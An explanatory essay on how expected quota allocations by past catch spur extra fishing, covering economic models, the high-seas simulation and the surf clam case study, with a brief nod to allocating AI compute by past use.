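# Speculative fishing for catch history before quotas are allocated, and what it implies for AI compute allowances

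## Why fishing quotas are usually allocated by past catch

Speculative fishing is fishing that boat owners do partly to earn a claim to future fishing rights. It arises because governments that divide a fishery into individual quotas usually allocate them in proportion to each owner's past landings, or catch history. Owners who expect a quota programme therefore have a reason to land more fish before it starts. The same incentive would arise if a government allocated anything else by past use, including any future allowances of computing power for AI developers.

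### Open access and the race to fish

Traditionally, a fish in the sea belongs to nobody until somebody lands it. Where anyone may fish, which economists call open access, a boat owner keeps the whole value of each extra fish, but other owners bear most of the loss from the smaller stock.

A committee of the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government, used a standard model to show where this leads. Let B be the weight of fish in the sea, f the number of boats, and q the fraction of the stock that one boat catches in a year. The fleet then catches qfB. If a tonne sells for p and a boat costs c a year to run (including a normal return on the owner's money), each boat brings in pqB, and new boats keep entering while pqB is above c. Entry stops only when the stock has fallen to c/(pq), where the fleet's revenue just covers its costs and leaves none of the surplus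 that the stock could have yielded. A single owner who valued future profits as highly as present ones would have stopped adding boats much sooner, with the stock halfway between c/(pq) and its unfished level.

The Pacific coast fishery for widow rockfish shows how quickly fishing can expand. In 1979 a trawler skipper returning late from the fishing grounds saw a large school on the sonar and tried trawling it. Nine boats landed 3,291 tonnes that year. Two years later 70 boats landed 28,419 tonnes, and for 1983 the regional managers set the allowable catch at 10,500 tonnes.

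That kind of limit is a total allowable catch, which is the most fish of one stock that the whole fleet may land in a season or year. Scientists estimate the size of the stock, managers decide what fraction the fleet may take, and the regulator closes the fishery when landings reach the limit. This can protect the fish, but it does not determine who catches them, so owners compete to catch as much as possible before the closure, in what is called the race to fish. An owner who buys a stronger engine catches more and leaves less for the others, who then buy stronger engines too, and the fleet lands the same tonnage at a higher cost. Seasons get shorter, crews go out in bad weather, and the catch reaches processors in gluts.

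Limiting the number of boats doesn't end the race for fish. *Some Facts About Catch Shares*, an explainer from the University of Washington's Sustainable Fisheries UW, notes that a permit lets its holder fish but doesn't guarantee any catch. The US surf clam fishery stopped admitting new boats in 1978, but the owners already in it kept overinvesting.

### What an individual quota changes

An individual fishing quota is one holder's right to a stated share of the total allowable catch. *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten fishers who each hold 10% of a 10,000-pound limit. Each may land 1,000 pounds, or 500 if the limit drops to 5,000. Nobody can take another holder's portion by leaving port earlier, so holders can wait for calm weather or a better price. If holders can also sell the right, it is called an individual transferable quota. "Catch share"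 is a broader term that also covers quotas held by groups.

The theory seems to hold up reasonably well. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested it on US fisheries (39, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers*, 2017) and found that catch shares slow the race on average. Sea Grant's *Research highlight* (2017) noted exceptions among fisheries that take several species at once.

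The economist Francis Christy argued for quotas of this sort in 1973 and acknowledged, in footnotes and asides, that dividing them up for the first time would be difficult. It has been difficult in practice, and the National Academies committee's full report, *Sharing the Fish* (National Research Council, 1999), called it the most controversial part of implementing a quota programme.

### A lasting asset, free of charge

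This first division is called the initial allocation. The regulator gives each recipient a percentage of the catch in every future year, usually for as long as the programme lasts, and in most programmes the holder can sell or lease it. American recipients had paid nothing for theirs when the National Research Council's committee reported. Legally, a US quota is only a permit that the government may revoke without compensation, but the committee expected holders to put up strong political resistance if it tried.

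The price of quota depends on the profits that buyers expect from it, so a first recipient who sells collects those profits as a windfall, and the buyer has to earn the money back by fishing. Byrne, Oostdijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Transitional Gains Trap in Grandfathered Individual Transferable Quota Fisheries*, study a consequence that other economists had suspected. Once the original recipients have sold, a regulator who takes quota back imposes a loss on people who paid for it, instead of cancelling a windfall. If that is right, each sale makes a poor initial allocation harder to correct.

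Owners fight over the allocation formula, and small changes in it move a lot of money. For example, according to the committee's chapter *Considerations for a National Policy on Individual Fishing Quotas*, a formula based mainly on the last two years' landings favours newcomers, while a ten-year average favours long-standing fishers, along with some who have already left.

### How common allocation by history is

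The best count comes from Lynham (2013), in *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?*, which collected the original allocation rules of 158 large fisheries around the world. About 54% of them allocated all or nearly all of the quota by historical catch. Another 37% mixed several methods, 6% used equal shares and 3% used auctions. Counting the mixed cases, 91% gave out at least some of the quota by history. Lynham kept these figures in the version that the journal *Marine Policy* published in 2014. (The working paper's country-by-country table lists 154 of the 158 fisheries as using history, which would be 97%. The discrepancy hardly matters for the conclusion.)

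The database covers only programmes that began by 2004, but Spiegel and colleagues count 17 catch share programmes in the United States today and describe historical catch as the typical basis for the first allocation. Regulators mostly chose equal shares where the boats already had similar catches, so those allocations differed little from ones based on past catch.

By Lynham's count, governments later revised 41% of the allocations that used catch history. All of those revisions were in New Zealand, Iceland, the Netherlands, Estonia and Russia. None were in Australia, Canada or the United States, so an American or Canadian owner would have been sensible to treat the first allocation as final.

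Giving out rights for free in proportion to past use is called grandfathering, and it is common outside fishing too. In *Assigning property rights in the common pool*, the economist Gary Libecap compared fisheries with oil, water, radio frequencies and pollution permits, and found that a resource's existing users generally get the rights to it.

### The case for using history, and the case against

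Quotas are probably allocated by past catch mainly to win political support from existing fishers. They have the most to lose from a new system, and in the United States the industry has a large role on the regional councils that design it. Lynham calls free quota the "carrot" that gets fishers to agree. Libecap goes further and treats grandfathering as necessary for that support.

Allocating quota by past catch also recognises the money owners have sunk into boats and gear that have little use elsewhere. Libecap argues that recognising past investment makes future investment safer, and that people with a long record in a fishery may well be its lowest-cost producers. If they are, giving them the quota directly avoids a round of trading, which matters where trades are costly or the rules restrict them.

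Past catch is also a convenient basis for allocation because landings are typically recorded and can be checked. The National Research Council found that fishermen regard landings as a fair measure of participation. A programme that starts from the existing pattern of landings causes little disruption at first, even if later sales concentrate the quota in fewer hands.

The obvious objection is that the formula rewards people for having caught the most fish. In a depleted fishery, the boats with the longest catch records may be the ones that did the most damage. The National Research Council noted that catch history can reward fishers who raised their landings at the expense of good stewardship, for instance by killing a lot of unwanted species. Someone who moved between species from year to year, and so put less pressure on any one of them, may get a smaller quota.

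Hired skippers and deckhands have mostly received no quota, because the early US programmes gave it to vessel owners. The usual justification is that nobody recorded who crewed which boat, but Iceland documented its crews fully and also left them out of its allocation, according to the committee's chapter on national policy.

Since 2007, US law has required the councils to consider employment, investment, dependence on the fishery and the participation of fishing communities, as well as current and historical harvests. Even so, Spiegel and colleagues find that many programmes entrench whoever was dominant before. A recent review, *Distributional Outcomes and Governance in Marine Fisheries* (Grainger, Nøstbakken and colleagues, 2025), concludes that much of the economics literature leaves the question of who gains and who loses underdeveloped.

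### From the first talk of quotas to the last appeal

All of these arguments assume the catch record is fixed. But a quota programme takes years to set up, and fishers can add to their records in the meantime.

The process starts when a council discusses quotas at a public meeting, or when officials begin collecting data that only a quota programme would need. The negotiations that follow can be very long. Alaska's halibut and sablefish programme began in 1995 after 14 years of deliberation. At some point the regulator picks the qualifying period, meaning the years whose landings will count. Officials then work out each owner's share, the programme begins, and owners who think their share is wrong appeal.

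New Zealand went through these steps quickly. The government chose 1982 to 1984 as the qualifying years for its inshore fisheries and sent fishers their catch figures in 1985. Each fisher could choose two of the three years to average, and the system began on 1 October 1986. Lengthy appeals followed. Other programmes had very different gaps between the last qualifying year and the first year of quotas, based on the dates in Lynham and in Spiegel and colleagues.

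| Fishery | Landings that counted | Quotas began |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland, cod and other bottom fish | 1981–83 | 1984 |
| New Zealand, inshore species | 1982–84 | 1986 |
| US surf clam | 1979–88 | 1990 |
| US wreckfish (half of the quota) | 1987–90 | 1992 |
| British Columbia, groundfish trawl | 1986–89 | 1997 |
| US Northeast groundfish (quota held through groups) | 1996–2006 | 2010 |

A race for catch history can start as soon as fishers expect quotas and believe that landings from now on might count. It differs from the race to fish, in which fishers compete for the current season's catch until the season closes. Individual quotas are the remedy for the race to fish, but the prospect of them sets off the race for catch history, in which fishers compete for a share of every later season's catch.

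Owners can gain quota by catching more in the qualifying year, as a hypothetical example shows. Ten boats land 100 tonnes each that year, with no binding limit on the total, and the regulator later divides a 1,000-tonne annual limit by catch history. Each boat gets 10%, or 100 tonnes a year. If one owner had landed 150 tonnes instead, that boat's share would be 150 out of 1,050, or about 14.3%. Its owner could then land 143 tonnes every year because of one season's extra work, while the other nine boats would get about 95 tonnes each. If all ten owners had landed 150 tonnes, each would still get 10%, but they would have taken another 500 tonnes of fish from the sea. (With a strictly enforced catch limit already in place, the extra effort would mostly shift fish between boats and shorten the season.) The choice is starkest for the owner of an idle boat, who may get no quota at all without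 landings.

Libecap accepts that people may waste money racing to establish claims. But he argues that the race uses up the whole value of the resource only if the racers are all alike, and that the winners may be the most efficient producers. The second argument seems doubtful for fishing, because the boat that adds the most landings in the years that count could just as easily belong to an owner whose bank will wait for repayment or who learned the rules early.

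His own evidence on oil also supports the opposite conclusion. When American states began rationing oil production, they based each producer's quota partly on the number and depth of its wells, so producers drilled more deep, expensive wells.

The National Research Council reported considerable evidence that council discussions, and even some kinds of data collection, had drawn in new boats and increased fishing effort before quotas were in place. Witnesses described the problem in the halibut and sablefish, surf clam and Pacific sablefish fisheries. Their testimony is decent evidence that fishers responded, but it doesn't show how much more they caught. The committee also thought that delay made the problem worse, particularly when a council postponed its control date, the announced date after which landings or entry may not count. Congress had added to the delay in 1996 by freezing all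 new quota programmes, which stopped two well-advanced plans.

The incentive to build up catch history can persist after quotas are allocated. From 1985 to 1987, an Icelandic owner could opt out of the vessel quota, fish under limits on effort instead, and use high catches from those years to claim a bigger share. Quotas that expire carry a similar risk. The National Research Council warned that they would probably cause a burst of investment just before they lapsed, as people positioned themselves for the next allocation.

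## Estimating how much extra fishing an expected quota will cause

An owner who expects quotas has a reason to keep fishing until one more tonne costs more than the fish and the extra quota are worth together. To predict the extra fishing, a regulator therefore needs to know what a tonne of catch history is worth to an owner and how fast the owner's costs rise when the boat works harder. The value of catch history is fairly easy to estimate, but the costs are harder, and published models mostly assume them.

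### What one more tonne of history is worth

Suppose all the quota in a fishery will be worth V once the programme starts, and the regulator will divide it by catch history. If the fleet's landings in the qualifying period add up to H tonnes, a boat that landed h of them gets quota worth V × h/H. One more tonne raises both h and H by one, so the boat gains about

V(1 − s)/H

where s is the share of the history that the boat already has.

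Say V is $100 million and the fleet landed 10,000 tonnes in the only qualifying year. An extra tonne then earns a small boat about $10,000 of quota. An owner with a large share of the history earns less, because each new tonne reduces the quota earned by the owner's earlier catch. Someone with 10% of the history gains $9,000, and someone with half gains $5,000. If five such years count instead of one, H is 50,000 tonnes and the small boat earns only about $2,000.

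Owners have to wait for the quota and may never get it, so these figures must be multiplied by the probability that the programme happens and by a discount factor, the value today of a dollar received on the starting date. With a probability of 50% and a discount factor of 0.8, the $10,000 becomes $4,000 and the $2,000 becomes $800. If fish sells for $3,000 a tonne, the single qualifying year more than doubles what an extra tonne brings in, while the five-year period adds about a quarter.

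Long negotiations, such as Alaska's fourteen years, shrink the reward further. To an owner who discounts the future at 10% a year, $10,000 of quota fourteen years away is worth about $2,600 today, even if the owner is certain of getting it. That value grows by 10% a year as the date approaches, so if each qualifying year's catch counts equally, the incentive to fish more is weakest when talk of quotas starts and strongest just before the qualifying period ends.

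### What owners have paid for quota

Whether $10,000 a tonne is realistic depends on the price of quota compared with the price of fish, and red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico has a good public record of both. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Gulf of America Red Snapper Individual Fishing Quota Report* (2025), buyers in 2024 paid an average of $46.08 for the lasting right to land one pound a year, while the fish sold for $6.40 a pound at the dock. If a government introduced quotas at those prices, with an annual limit equal to the landings of a single qualifying year, an extra pound of catch history would earn a small boat quota worth about seven times the price of the fish. With five qualifying years, the quota would be worth 1.4 times the price.

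Prices from the programme's first year, 2007, are probably a better guide to what owners expect beforehand, since at that stage nobody knows how well the programme will work. In 2024 dollars, the right to a pound a year cost $16.01 then and a pound of fish sold for $5.32, which is a ratio of three. With five qualifying years, the reward would have been about 60% of the price of the fish. (The 2007 figure is shaky. It rests on 21 transfers, because most people who reported a transfer that year gave no price or an implausible one.)

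A regulator could use the same data to guess V where no quota market exists. Leasing a pound of red snapper quota for one year cost 18% of the purchase price in 2007 and 9% in 2024, a fall that the National Marine Fisheries Service attributes to owners' growing confidence in the programme. Buyers therefore paid between five and six years' lease income for the lasting right in 2007, and about eleven years' in 2024. The regulator could estimate the yearly profit on a tonne of quota, multiply by something in that range, and multiply again by the expected annual limit. If managers plan to cut the catch to half of past landings, for example, each tonne of history will earn only half a tonne of quota.

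### From dollars to tonnes

Estimating the extra catch requires an assumption about costs. Suppose a hundred identical boats each land 100 tonnes a year, and the last tonne just covers its cost. Beyond that, each boat loses $100 on the first extra tonne, $200 on the second, and so on. With V at $100 million, even odds and a discount factor of 0.8, the expected reward for the first extra tonne is nearly $4,000.

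If only one owner fished extra to build catch history, that owner would land about 39 extra tonnes. When all hundred owners do it, total catch history grows, each tonne earns a smaller share of the quota, and they stop at about 30 extra tonnes each. The fleet lands 13,000 tonnes instead of 10,000. Each owner loses about $46,000 on the extra fishing and still gets 1% of the quota, the same share as after an ordinary year.

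Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

| Qualifying years | Growth in loss per extra tonne | Expected reward for the first extra tonne | Extra landings per boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, still to come | $100 | $3,960 | 30 tonnes |
| One, still to come | $400 | $3,960 | 9 tonnes |
| Five, all still to come | $100 | $792 | 7 tonnes a year, 37 in all |
| Five, four of them already over | $100 | $792 | 8 tonnes |

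A regulator who knows the quota's value but not the costs of fishing could easily misjudge the extra catch by a factor of three. In the five-year rows, basing the allocation on five years of catch cuts the reward per tonne by 80%, but if all five years lie ahead, owners can earn that smaller reward in each of them. They land slightly more extra fish than in the one-year race, at less than a third of the cost, because they can spread the trips out. A long qualifying period therefore reduces extra fishing mainly when most of the period has already passed.

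### Costello and Grainger's condition

The economists Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, generalized this calculation to cover polluters who expect emission permits as well as fishers who expect quotas. Their model has two periods. In the first, no regulation limits how much firms extract. In the second, a market in extraction rights may begin, with free allocations that depend on how much each firm extracted in the first period.

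Write π(e) for a firm's first-period profit when it extracts e tonnes, ω for the probability that the market arrives, and δ for the discount factor. The free allocation is worth F + θe, where F is a fixed sum for everyone (zero under pure grandfathering) and θ is the reward for each tonne of history. Leaving out the terms that the firm's first-period choice can't affect, the firm maximises

π(e) + δω(F + θe)

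and the best choice is the one where

marginal profit = −δωθ.

Marginal profit is what the firm earns on its last tonne, before counting any quota. A firm that expects no market fishes until this is zero, as the hundred boats did at 100 tonnes. If the firm expects grandfathering, θ is positive and the right-hand side is negative, so it keeps fishing past the break-even point until the loss on the last tonne equals the reward it expects. The larger θ is, the more the firm fishes. The paper recommends reverse-grandfathering, which makes θ negative, so that firms that extracted more get less quota.

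Replacing θ with V(1 − s)/H gives the share example again. In the paper, though, θ is a fixed number of dollars, so one firm's history doesn't dilute another's and a firm's existing share doesn't affect its incentive. Costello and Grainger also assume that each firm ignores its own effect on the stock, which seems reasonable for one boat among thousands but much less so for a country.

Firms that would otherwise have stayed away might also enter to collect an allocation. In the model, a higher θ makes entry more attractive, but it also leads other firms to fish more, which thins the stock and partly offsets that attraction. The entrants are the least productive firms and extract little, so the paper treats them as a minor problem.

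### A simulated race on the high seas

To see how large the effect might be, Costello and Grainger simulated a market in fishing rights for the high seas, the waters beyond any country's 200-mile zone. No government or international body has set up such a market, and the racing between boats was simulated rather than observed.

The simulation uses satellite tracking of 4,898 real vessels that fished the high seas in 2018, with an estimated catch for each. The paper assumes that these vessels faced no regulation and expected none, and then infers each vessel's productivity from its catch. In the simulation, fish sells for $1,500 a tonne. Without regulation, the stock settles at 32 million tonnes, and the fleet lands 4.8 million tonnes a year at a profit of $3.6 billion.

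Now the owners learn that each tonne of catch history will earn them quota worth $500. They're certain the quota market is coming, and they discount the quota's value by 10%, so an extra tonne of catch is worth $450 to them on top of its price. Compared with no regulation, the stock ends up 45% lower, the annual catch 28% lower, and the fleet's profit from fishing 50% lower.

A race to land more fish raises landings at first but eventually lowers them. In the model, a boat's catch from a given stock rises in proportion to the value of a tonne, so an increase from $1,500 to $1,950 leads every boat to catch 30% more. The fleet would land about 6.2 million tonnes in the first year. But a stock of 32 million tonnes replaces only 4.8 million a year, so it shrinks, and the same effort catches less. The stock stops shrinking at 17.6 million tonnes, 45% below where it started. Boats then take a 30%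 larger share of this smaller stock and land 3.4 million tonnes a year, which natural growth replaces.

This result depends partly on where the stock started. In the model, the stock grows fastest at half its unfished size, which is roughly 40 million tonnes. The unregulated fleet had already pushed it below that level, so any further depletion reduced the yield. In a lightly fished stock, a race could permanently raise the catch, at least if it didn't push the stock below half its unfished size.

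Profit falls more than catch does because fishing gets more expensive. Each boat ends up spending $1,950 to catch its last tonne, which it sells for $1,500. The average cost of a tonne rises from $750 to $975.

A second version of the simulation follows the stock year by year, with fishers anticipating the market for 20 years before it opens. The expected quota gives them a stronger incentive to fish as the opening date approaches. The stock is depleted by the time the market opens, so the regulator has to hold catches down for years to bring it back to the level it would have had in an unregulated fishery.

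### How far to trust the simulation

The direction of the result is convincing, but the percentages depend heavily on the authors' assumptions. The most important is how much more each boat would catch for another $450 a tonne. The tracking data show how much each boat caught in 2018 but not how it would respond to that reward, so the 30% figure comes from the assumed shape of the cost curve. If boats were already close to their limits, the response would be smaller, as in the second row of the table above.

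If the quota has even odds instead of being certain, the same equations put the stock a little over a fifth below the unregulated level and the catch 11% below it. These declines are serious but much smaller than under certainty.

The cost curve also implies that the unregulated fleet keeps half of its revenue as profit. Costello and Grainger themselves cite an estimate that revenue on the high seas (about $7.7 billion a year) is roughly equal to costs ($6.2 billion to $8.0 billion). They argue that the better boats probably still make money, which may well be true, but the 50% fall is doubtful because it is measured from such an uncertain starting point.

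Other modelling choices probably understate the race. The simulation includes only the 4,898 vessels in the data, so nobody can build a new boat or bring back an idle one to claim quota. Witnesses told the National Research Council that this had happened in several American fisheries. The simulation also fixes the reward for catch history at $500 a tonne. Under a real share rule, the reward per tonne would rise as the catch fell, because the same quota would be divided among fewer tonnes of history. The simulated quota is worth about $2.7 billion a year. Dividing all of it by catch history would pay about $560 a tonne at the unregulated catch, and more with each year of decline. Under that rule, the same equations have no equilibrium, and the stock keeps shrinking for as long as the wait for quotas lasts, assuming that owners don't lower their valuation of the quota as the fish disappear.

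Measurements would settle some of this, but according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Benefits of Flipping Environmental Market Rules* (2023), Grainger still regarded measuring anticipation effects as a goal for future research. The closest measurement that the 2022 paper cites comes from a different kind of policy. Fishing pressure more than doubled in an area that a government had announced as a future marine reserve. Those fishers were about to lose access and had no quota to gain, so the case shows that fleets can respond quickly to an announcement but provides little evidence of how much extra fishing a race for catch history would cause.

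### When the competitors are two countries

A country with half the catch can't sensibly ignore its own effect on the stock. Bergland, Clark and Pedersen (2001) modelled this case in *Rent-Seeking and Quota Regulation of a Renewable Resource*, with two countries sharing a fish stock over two periods. Economists use "rent-seeking" to mean spending resources to capture wealth instead of creating it.

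Both countries fish freely in the first period. In the second, a total quota is set so that a required amount of fish is left at the end. Each country's share of that quota depends on its first-period catch, and both countries know these rules from the start. Catching an extra tonne in the first period raises a country's share, but it also shrinks the total quota by that tonne plus the growth it would have added.

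Which effect wins? Under a simple proportional rule, a country's own quota rises with its first-period catch if

rival's later quota > own first-period catch × (1 + g)

where g is the extra growth that one more tonne left in the sea would have produced. Suppose each country lands 100 tonnes at first and g is 0.2. If the total quota will be 300 tonnes, each expects 150, which is more than 120, so racing pays. A country that lands 101 tonnes instead gets 50.25% of 298.8 tonnes, or 150.14. If the total quota will be only 200 tonnes, the same extra tonne reduces the country's quota from 100 to 99.89.

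So if the condition holds, countries that expect quotas fish more than they would in a free-for-all. Otherwise, each country has a reason to hold back, because extra fishing now would reduce its own future quota.

Bergland and colleagues also compare the race with a more responsible kind of unregulated fishing, in which each country treats the required final stock as a limit on its own fishing. Expected quotas always lead to more first-period fishing than this, even when the shares are fixed in advance. A country that gets half the quota bears only half of any cut in it, so it worries less about the future stock than one that felt bound to make up the whole shortfall.

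The same reasoning explains why small boats so reliably race for catch history. A boat with 1% of the history gains nearly the full value of an extra tonne and bears only 1% of the resulting loss of quota. If two countries each have half the history, each gains half the value of an extra tonne and bears half the loss. Other things equal, the race should be more intense in fisheries with many small owners than in those where a few companies or countries hold most of the catch.

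#### How a rival responds

Bergland and colleagues find that overfishing by one country could lead the other to overfish either more or less.

The share rule alone can produce both responses. If a country has landed 100 tonnes and its rival 50, one more tonne adds about 0.22 percentage points to the country's share. If the rival catches up to 100, the gain from one more tonne rises to 0.25 points, so the country has a stronger reason to fish. If the rival reaches 300, the gain drops to 0.19 points, so the country has less reason to fish. A country that is ahead therefore tends to fish more when its rival does, while one that is behind tends to fish less.

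A rival's fishing also reduces the stock, which can lead a country to fish either more or less in response. If the rival has already thinned the stock, the second-period quota will be smaller and more expensive to catch, so the country has less to lose by fishing hard now. But costs can rise faster and faster as fish become scarce, and then each extra tonne taken now reduces the country's own later profits by more than the one before. If the cost of catching a tonne doesn't depend on the stock, and leaving aside the competition for shares, the country always cuts back when its rival expands.

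The order of moves also matters. Suppose one country fishes first and the other sees its catch before deciding how much to fish. If the second country would respond to a high catch by fishing more, the first holds back to avoid prompting this, and the two catch less in total than if they had chosen at the same time. If the second country would respond by fishing less, the first fishes more to discourage it, and the total could be higher or lower.

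Countries have had good reason to think that their catch history would count towards their quotas. Bergland and colleagues cite a study of 11 fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, where in about three-fifths of cases the first quotas moved a country's share by less than 2% of the total catch. They also mention that five countries divided a whaling quota in 1962 mostly by past catch, but the Soviet Union got considerably more than its record justified because it was building up its fleet. New ships may have helped it in that negotiation as much as landings did.

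### Competing for quota without fishing

An owner can also try to win quota by lobbying the people who write the formula. *Rent-Seeking in Natural Resource Quota Allocations* (Boyce, 1998) studies competition between groups of users who spend money to influence a political body that divides the quota among them.

Boyce finds that groups are likely to spend the most contesting the quota when the default, before any lobbying, gives all of it to one group. They spend less if there is a competitive market in quota after the allocation, or if the winners of any redistribution must fully compensate the losers. Combined with a well-chosen default, the compensation rule can reduce spending to zero while leaving the quota with the groups that value it most.

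This implies that extra landings are only part of the waste a regulator needs to estimate. Owners will presumably put money into whichever method gets them more quota per dollar. They'll fish if the formula is settled and only the landings can still change, but some will hire lawyers if the formula is still being negotiated. In that case, a regulator who looks only at catch figures will underestimate how much the fleet is spending to win quota.

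### What weakens the incentive

The expected reward for extra fishing falls if owners doubt that quotas will be introduced or don't know which years will count. If an owner thinks there's an even chance of quotas and a 30% chance that the current year will count towards them, the $10,000 tonne from the first example is worth $1,200 after discounting. The legal scholar Nash argues in *Allocation and Uncertainty* that legal uncertainty makes it harder for people to win more environmental rights of any kind by changing their behaviour. Bergland and colleagues add that owners would gain little from one big season under a formula based on average catches over unknown past years.

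Only strong doubt that quotas will be allocated would remove the incentive to fish for catch history. At 2024 red snapper prices, if quotas were based on a single year's catch, even a one-in-seven chance of receiving quota for a fish would be worth about as much as the fish itself.

Expensive trips limit the race more dependably. A boat that already fishes every safe day can't add much at any price, and a boat that has to travel further for each extra tonne will stop early. The main concern is boats with spare capacity, such as those tied up half the year and those whose owners hold a latent licence (a valid licence they don't use). An owner with no catch history has no earlier tonnes to dilute, so the first tonne earns the full V/H.

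A race also slows as the fish become scarcer and each tonne takes more fuel and time to find. That protects the stock only after the race has done a good deal of damage. In the high-seas simulation, this slowdown stopped the decline at 55% of the unregulated stock.

A strictly enforced total allowable catch works differently from all of these, because it limits the total catch without removing the reward for catch history. If the fleet can land only 10,000 tonnes, H stays at 10,000 tonnes however hard the owners fish. An extra tonne then causes no dilution, so its value rises from V(1 − s)/H to V/H. A large owner therefore has a stronger incentive under a binding limit than without one. An owner with half the history would gain $10,000 a tonne instead of $5,000, before any allowance for doubt or delay.

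Owners respond by spending more on boats, engines and crew. In the worst case, new boats keep joining until their extra costs equal the quota's whole expected value, which would be $40 million in the running example. This race for catch history is hard to distinguish from the ordinary race to fish. In the Alaskan halibut fishery, the number of boats grew and the season in many areas shrank to 24-hour openings before quotas began, even though the catch limit was steady or rising for some of that time. Some of those owners may have been building catch history, but the ordinary race would have made them hurry anyway.

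## Telling whether a race for catch history is under way

High prices and plentiful fish can also bring more boats out, so a growing fleet doesn't prove that owners want future quota. The best attempt to separate these causes compared two clam fisheries off the US mid-Atlantic coast. It found what looks like a race in the fishery where owners expected quotas, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the main figures.

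### Surf clams and ocean quahogs

Surf clams and ocean quahogs are both clams used mostly in chowder, sauces and breaded products. The same boats can dredge for either, although quahogs lie deeper and further out. Both fisheries moved to individual transferable quotas in 1990. Surf clam boat owners knew from the mid-1980s that a quota programme was being negotiated, and that quota would be given out free, based in some way on each boat's past harvests. But quahog boat owners generally thought the programme would cover only surf clams.

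The economist Sylvia Brandt (2003), in *A Tale of Two Clams*, treated this difference as a natural experiment. If the prospect of quotas changes how people fish, the surf clam fishery should have changed during the negotiations, but the quahog fishery should not have. Brandt used the logbooks that every boat licensed for federal waters had to keep. She divided 1980 to 1995 into three periods: five years of conventional limits on fishing, five years under the same limits while the regional council negotiated quotas, and six years under quotas.

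For each fishery and year, Brandt calculated an index of total factor productivity, which compares the clams landed with everything the fleet used to land them (boats, gear, fuel and labour). From one year to the next,

growth in productivity = growth in (landings ÷ clam stock) − Σ (cost share × growth in input)

where the sum covers all the inputs, and each input's share of costs is an average over the two years. Dividing by the stock keeps a good year for clams from looking like efficient fishing. Boats made up about half of the surf clam fleet's costs, so if 16% more boats landed the same clams with the same gear, fuel and labour, productivity would fall by about 7%.

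| Period | Active surf clam boats (median) | Surf clam productivity | Quahog productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–84, before negotiations | 119 | 1.071 | 1.022 |
| 1985–89, during negotiations | 138 | 1.012 | 1.009 |
| 1990–95, under quotas | 56 | 1.102 | 1.046 |

During the negotiations, productivity fell by 5.5% for surf clams and by 1.2% for quahogs. Under quotas, it rose by 8.9% for surf clams and by 3.7% for quahogs. In the version published in 2005, Brandt attributes the larger fall for surf clams to owners who brought idle boats back to build a catch record.

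### How the idle boats came back

The surf clam fleet grew even though the government had stopped issuing new licences in the late 1970s. Some owners had licensed boats they weren't using, and strict limits on fishing time had added to this idle capacity, which the National Research Council calls a "ghost fleet".

The council planned to attach quota to boats rather than owners, so someone with three licensed boats, one of them idle, could expect quota for only two unless the third landed some clams. The median number of active boats rose from 119 to 138, with a peak of 144 in 1986, and most of the returning boats were large. The National Research Council puts the number of licensed boats at about 140 throughout the freeze, so by 1986 nearly every boat licensed to fish for surf clams was doing so.

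Once quotas began in October 1990, an owner could keep or sell the quota without keeping the boat. Active boats fell from 128 that year to 75 in 1991.

Brandt's earlier dissertation on the same fisheries, *Coase and the Clams* (2001), also looked at who owned the boats. Companies that processed clams had reason to think that only boat owners would receive quota, and they increased their fleets from an average of 6.9 boats in 1983 to 8.3 in 1989, which is consistent with a race. However, the average fleet of other companies with three or more boats fell from 7.0 to 6.1 over the same years, even though they also stood to gain quota from extra boats.

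### Why quotas then look better than they are

If owners revive surplus boats before quotas begin and retire them afterwards, a simple before-and-after study will credit quotas with removing boats that the prospect of quotas had attracted. Surf clam productivity rose by 8.9% from 1985–89 to 1990–95, but by only 2.8% from 1980–84 to 1990–95, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement was recovery from the 1985–89 dip. Quahog productivity rose by 2.4% over the longer period.

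Brandt's dissertation criticises a 1998 study by the economist Weninger on these grounds. Weninger estimated that the 128 clam boats of 1989 cost $28.4 million a year to run, and that quotas would replace them with 21 to 25 boats costing $15.6 million. But the number of large boats had risen from 59 to 75 between 1980 and 1987. If they came back for the quota, part of the projected $12.8 million saving was the cost of the race. (The fleet also shrank less than Weninger had projected, and 42 boats were still fishing in 1999.)

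Changes in efficiency are also hard to interpret because boats leave at different rates. Brandt, in *Evaluating Tradable Property Rights for Natural Resources*, argues that before-and-after studies confuse the exit of surplus boats with changes in each firm's efficiency. If the least efficient boats leave, average efficiency rises even when none of the remaining boats has improved.

### How well the clam evidence holds up

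The surf clam productivity index fell by 0.059, about a third of its standard deviation between years in 1980–84 (0.180). With five years in each period, a fall of this size could easily be due to chance.

The dissertation used a different index, with only three inputs and another way of valuing boats. This index fell much further, from an average of 0.84 in 1980–84 to 0.69 in 1985–90, then recovered to 0.85. The drop was 18%, or 13% without the unusually good year of 1980. Both indexes fell, which is somewhat reassuring, but the sizes of the falls differ too much to give a useful estimate of the loss from a race.

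Quahogs are also a poor comparison group, because by the middle of the negotiations almost every quahog boat was a surf clam boat as well.

| What the boats landed | Boats in 1983 | Boats in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Surf clams only | 89 | 74 |
| Quahogs only | 8 | 2 |
| Both | 28 | 70 |
| Total | 125 | 146 |

The number of boats landing quahogs doubled in those three years, from 36 to 72, while the number landing surf clams rose by 23%. Brandt attributes the overlap to the short hours for surf clam fishing, which gave owners a reason to use their boats elsewhere. But boats that owners revived to get surf clam quota could also have fished for quahogs, lowering productivity in both fisheries. If so, the comparison would understate the effect of the race.

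The limits on fishing time have the opposite effect, and they're probably the more serious problem. They applied to surf clams but not quahogs. A surf clam boat could fish for an average of 33 hours a week in 1980, 12 in 1984, 5 in 1985 and just under 4 in 1986. An owner has to pay for the voyage to the clam beds whether the boat then dredges for a day or a few hours, so productivity would probably have dropped in 1985 even without any talk of quotas. The hours had already fallen by almost two-thirds by 1984, before the fleet grew, although extra boats do use up the annual limit faster, which leads managers to cut the hours further.

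The limits on fishing time applied to each boat separately, which gave owners another reason to revive idle ones. When each boat could fish only four hours a week, the obvious way to land more clams was to run a second boat. From 1987 the rules allowed every boat 25 six-hour trips a year, whatever its size, so a large idle boat could be worth reviving for that year's clams alone. The mass retirement of boats in 1991 doesn't show why owners had revived idle boats either, because quotas removed both the limits on fishing time and the reason to build catch history.

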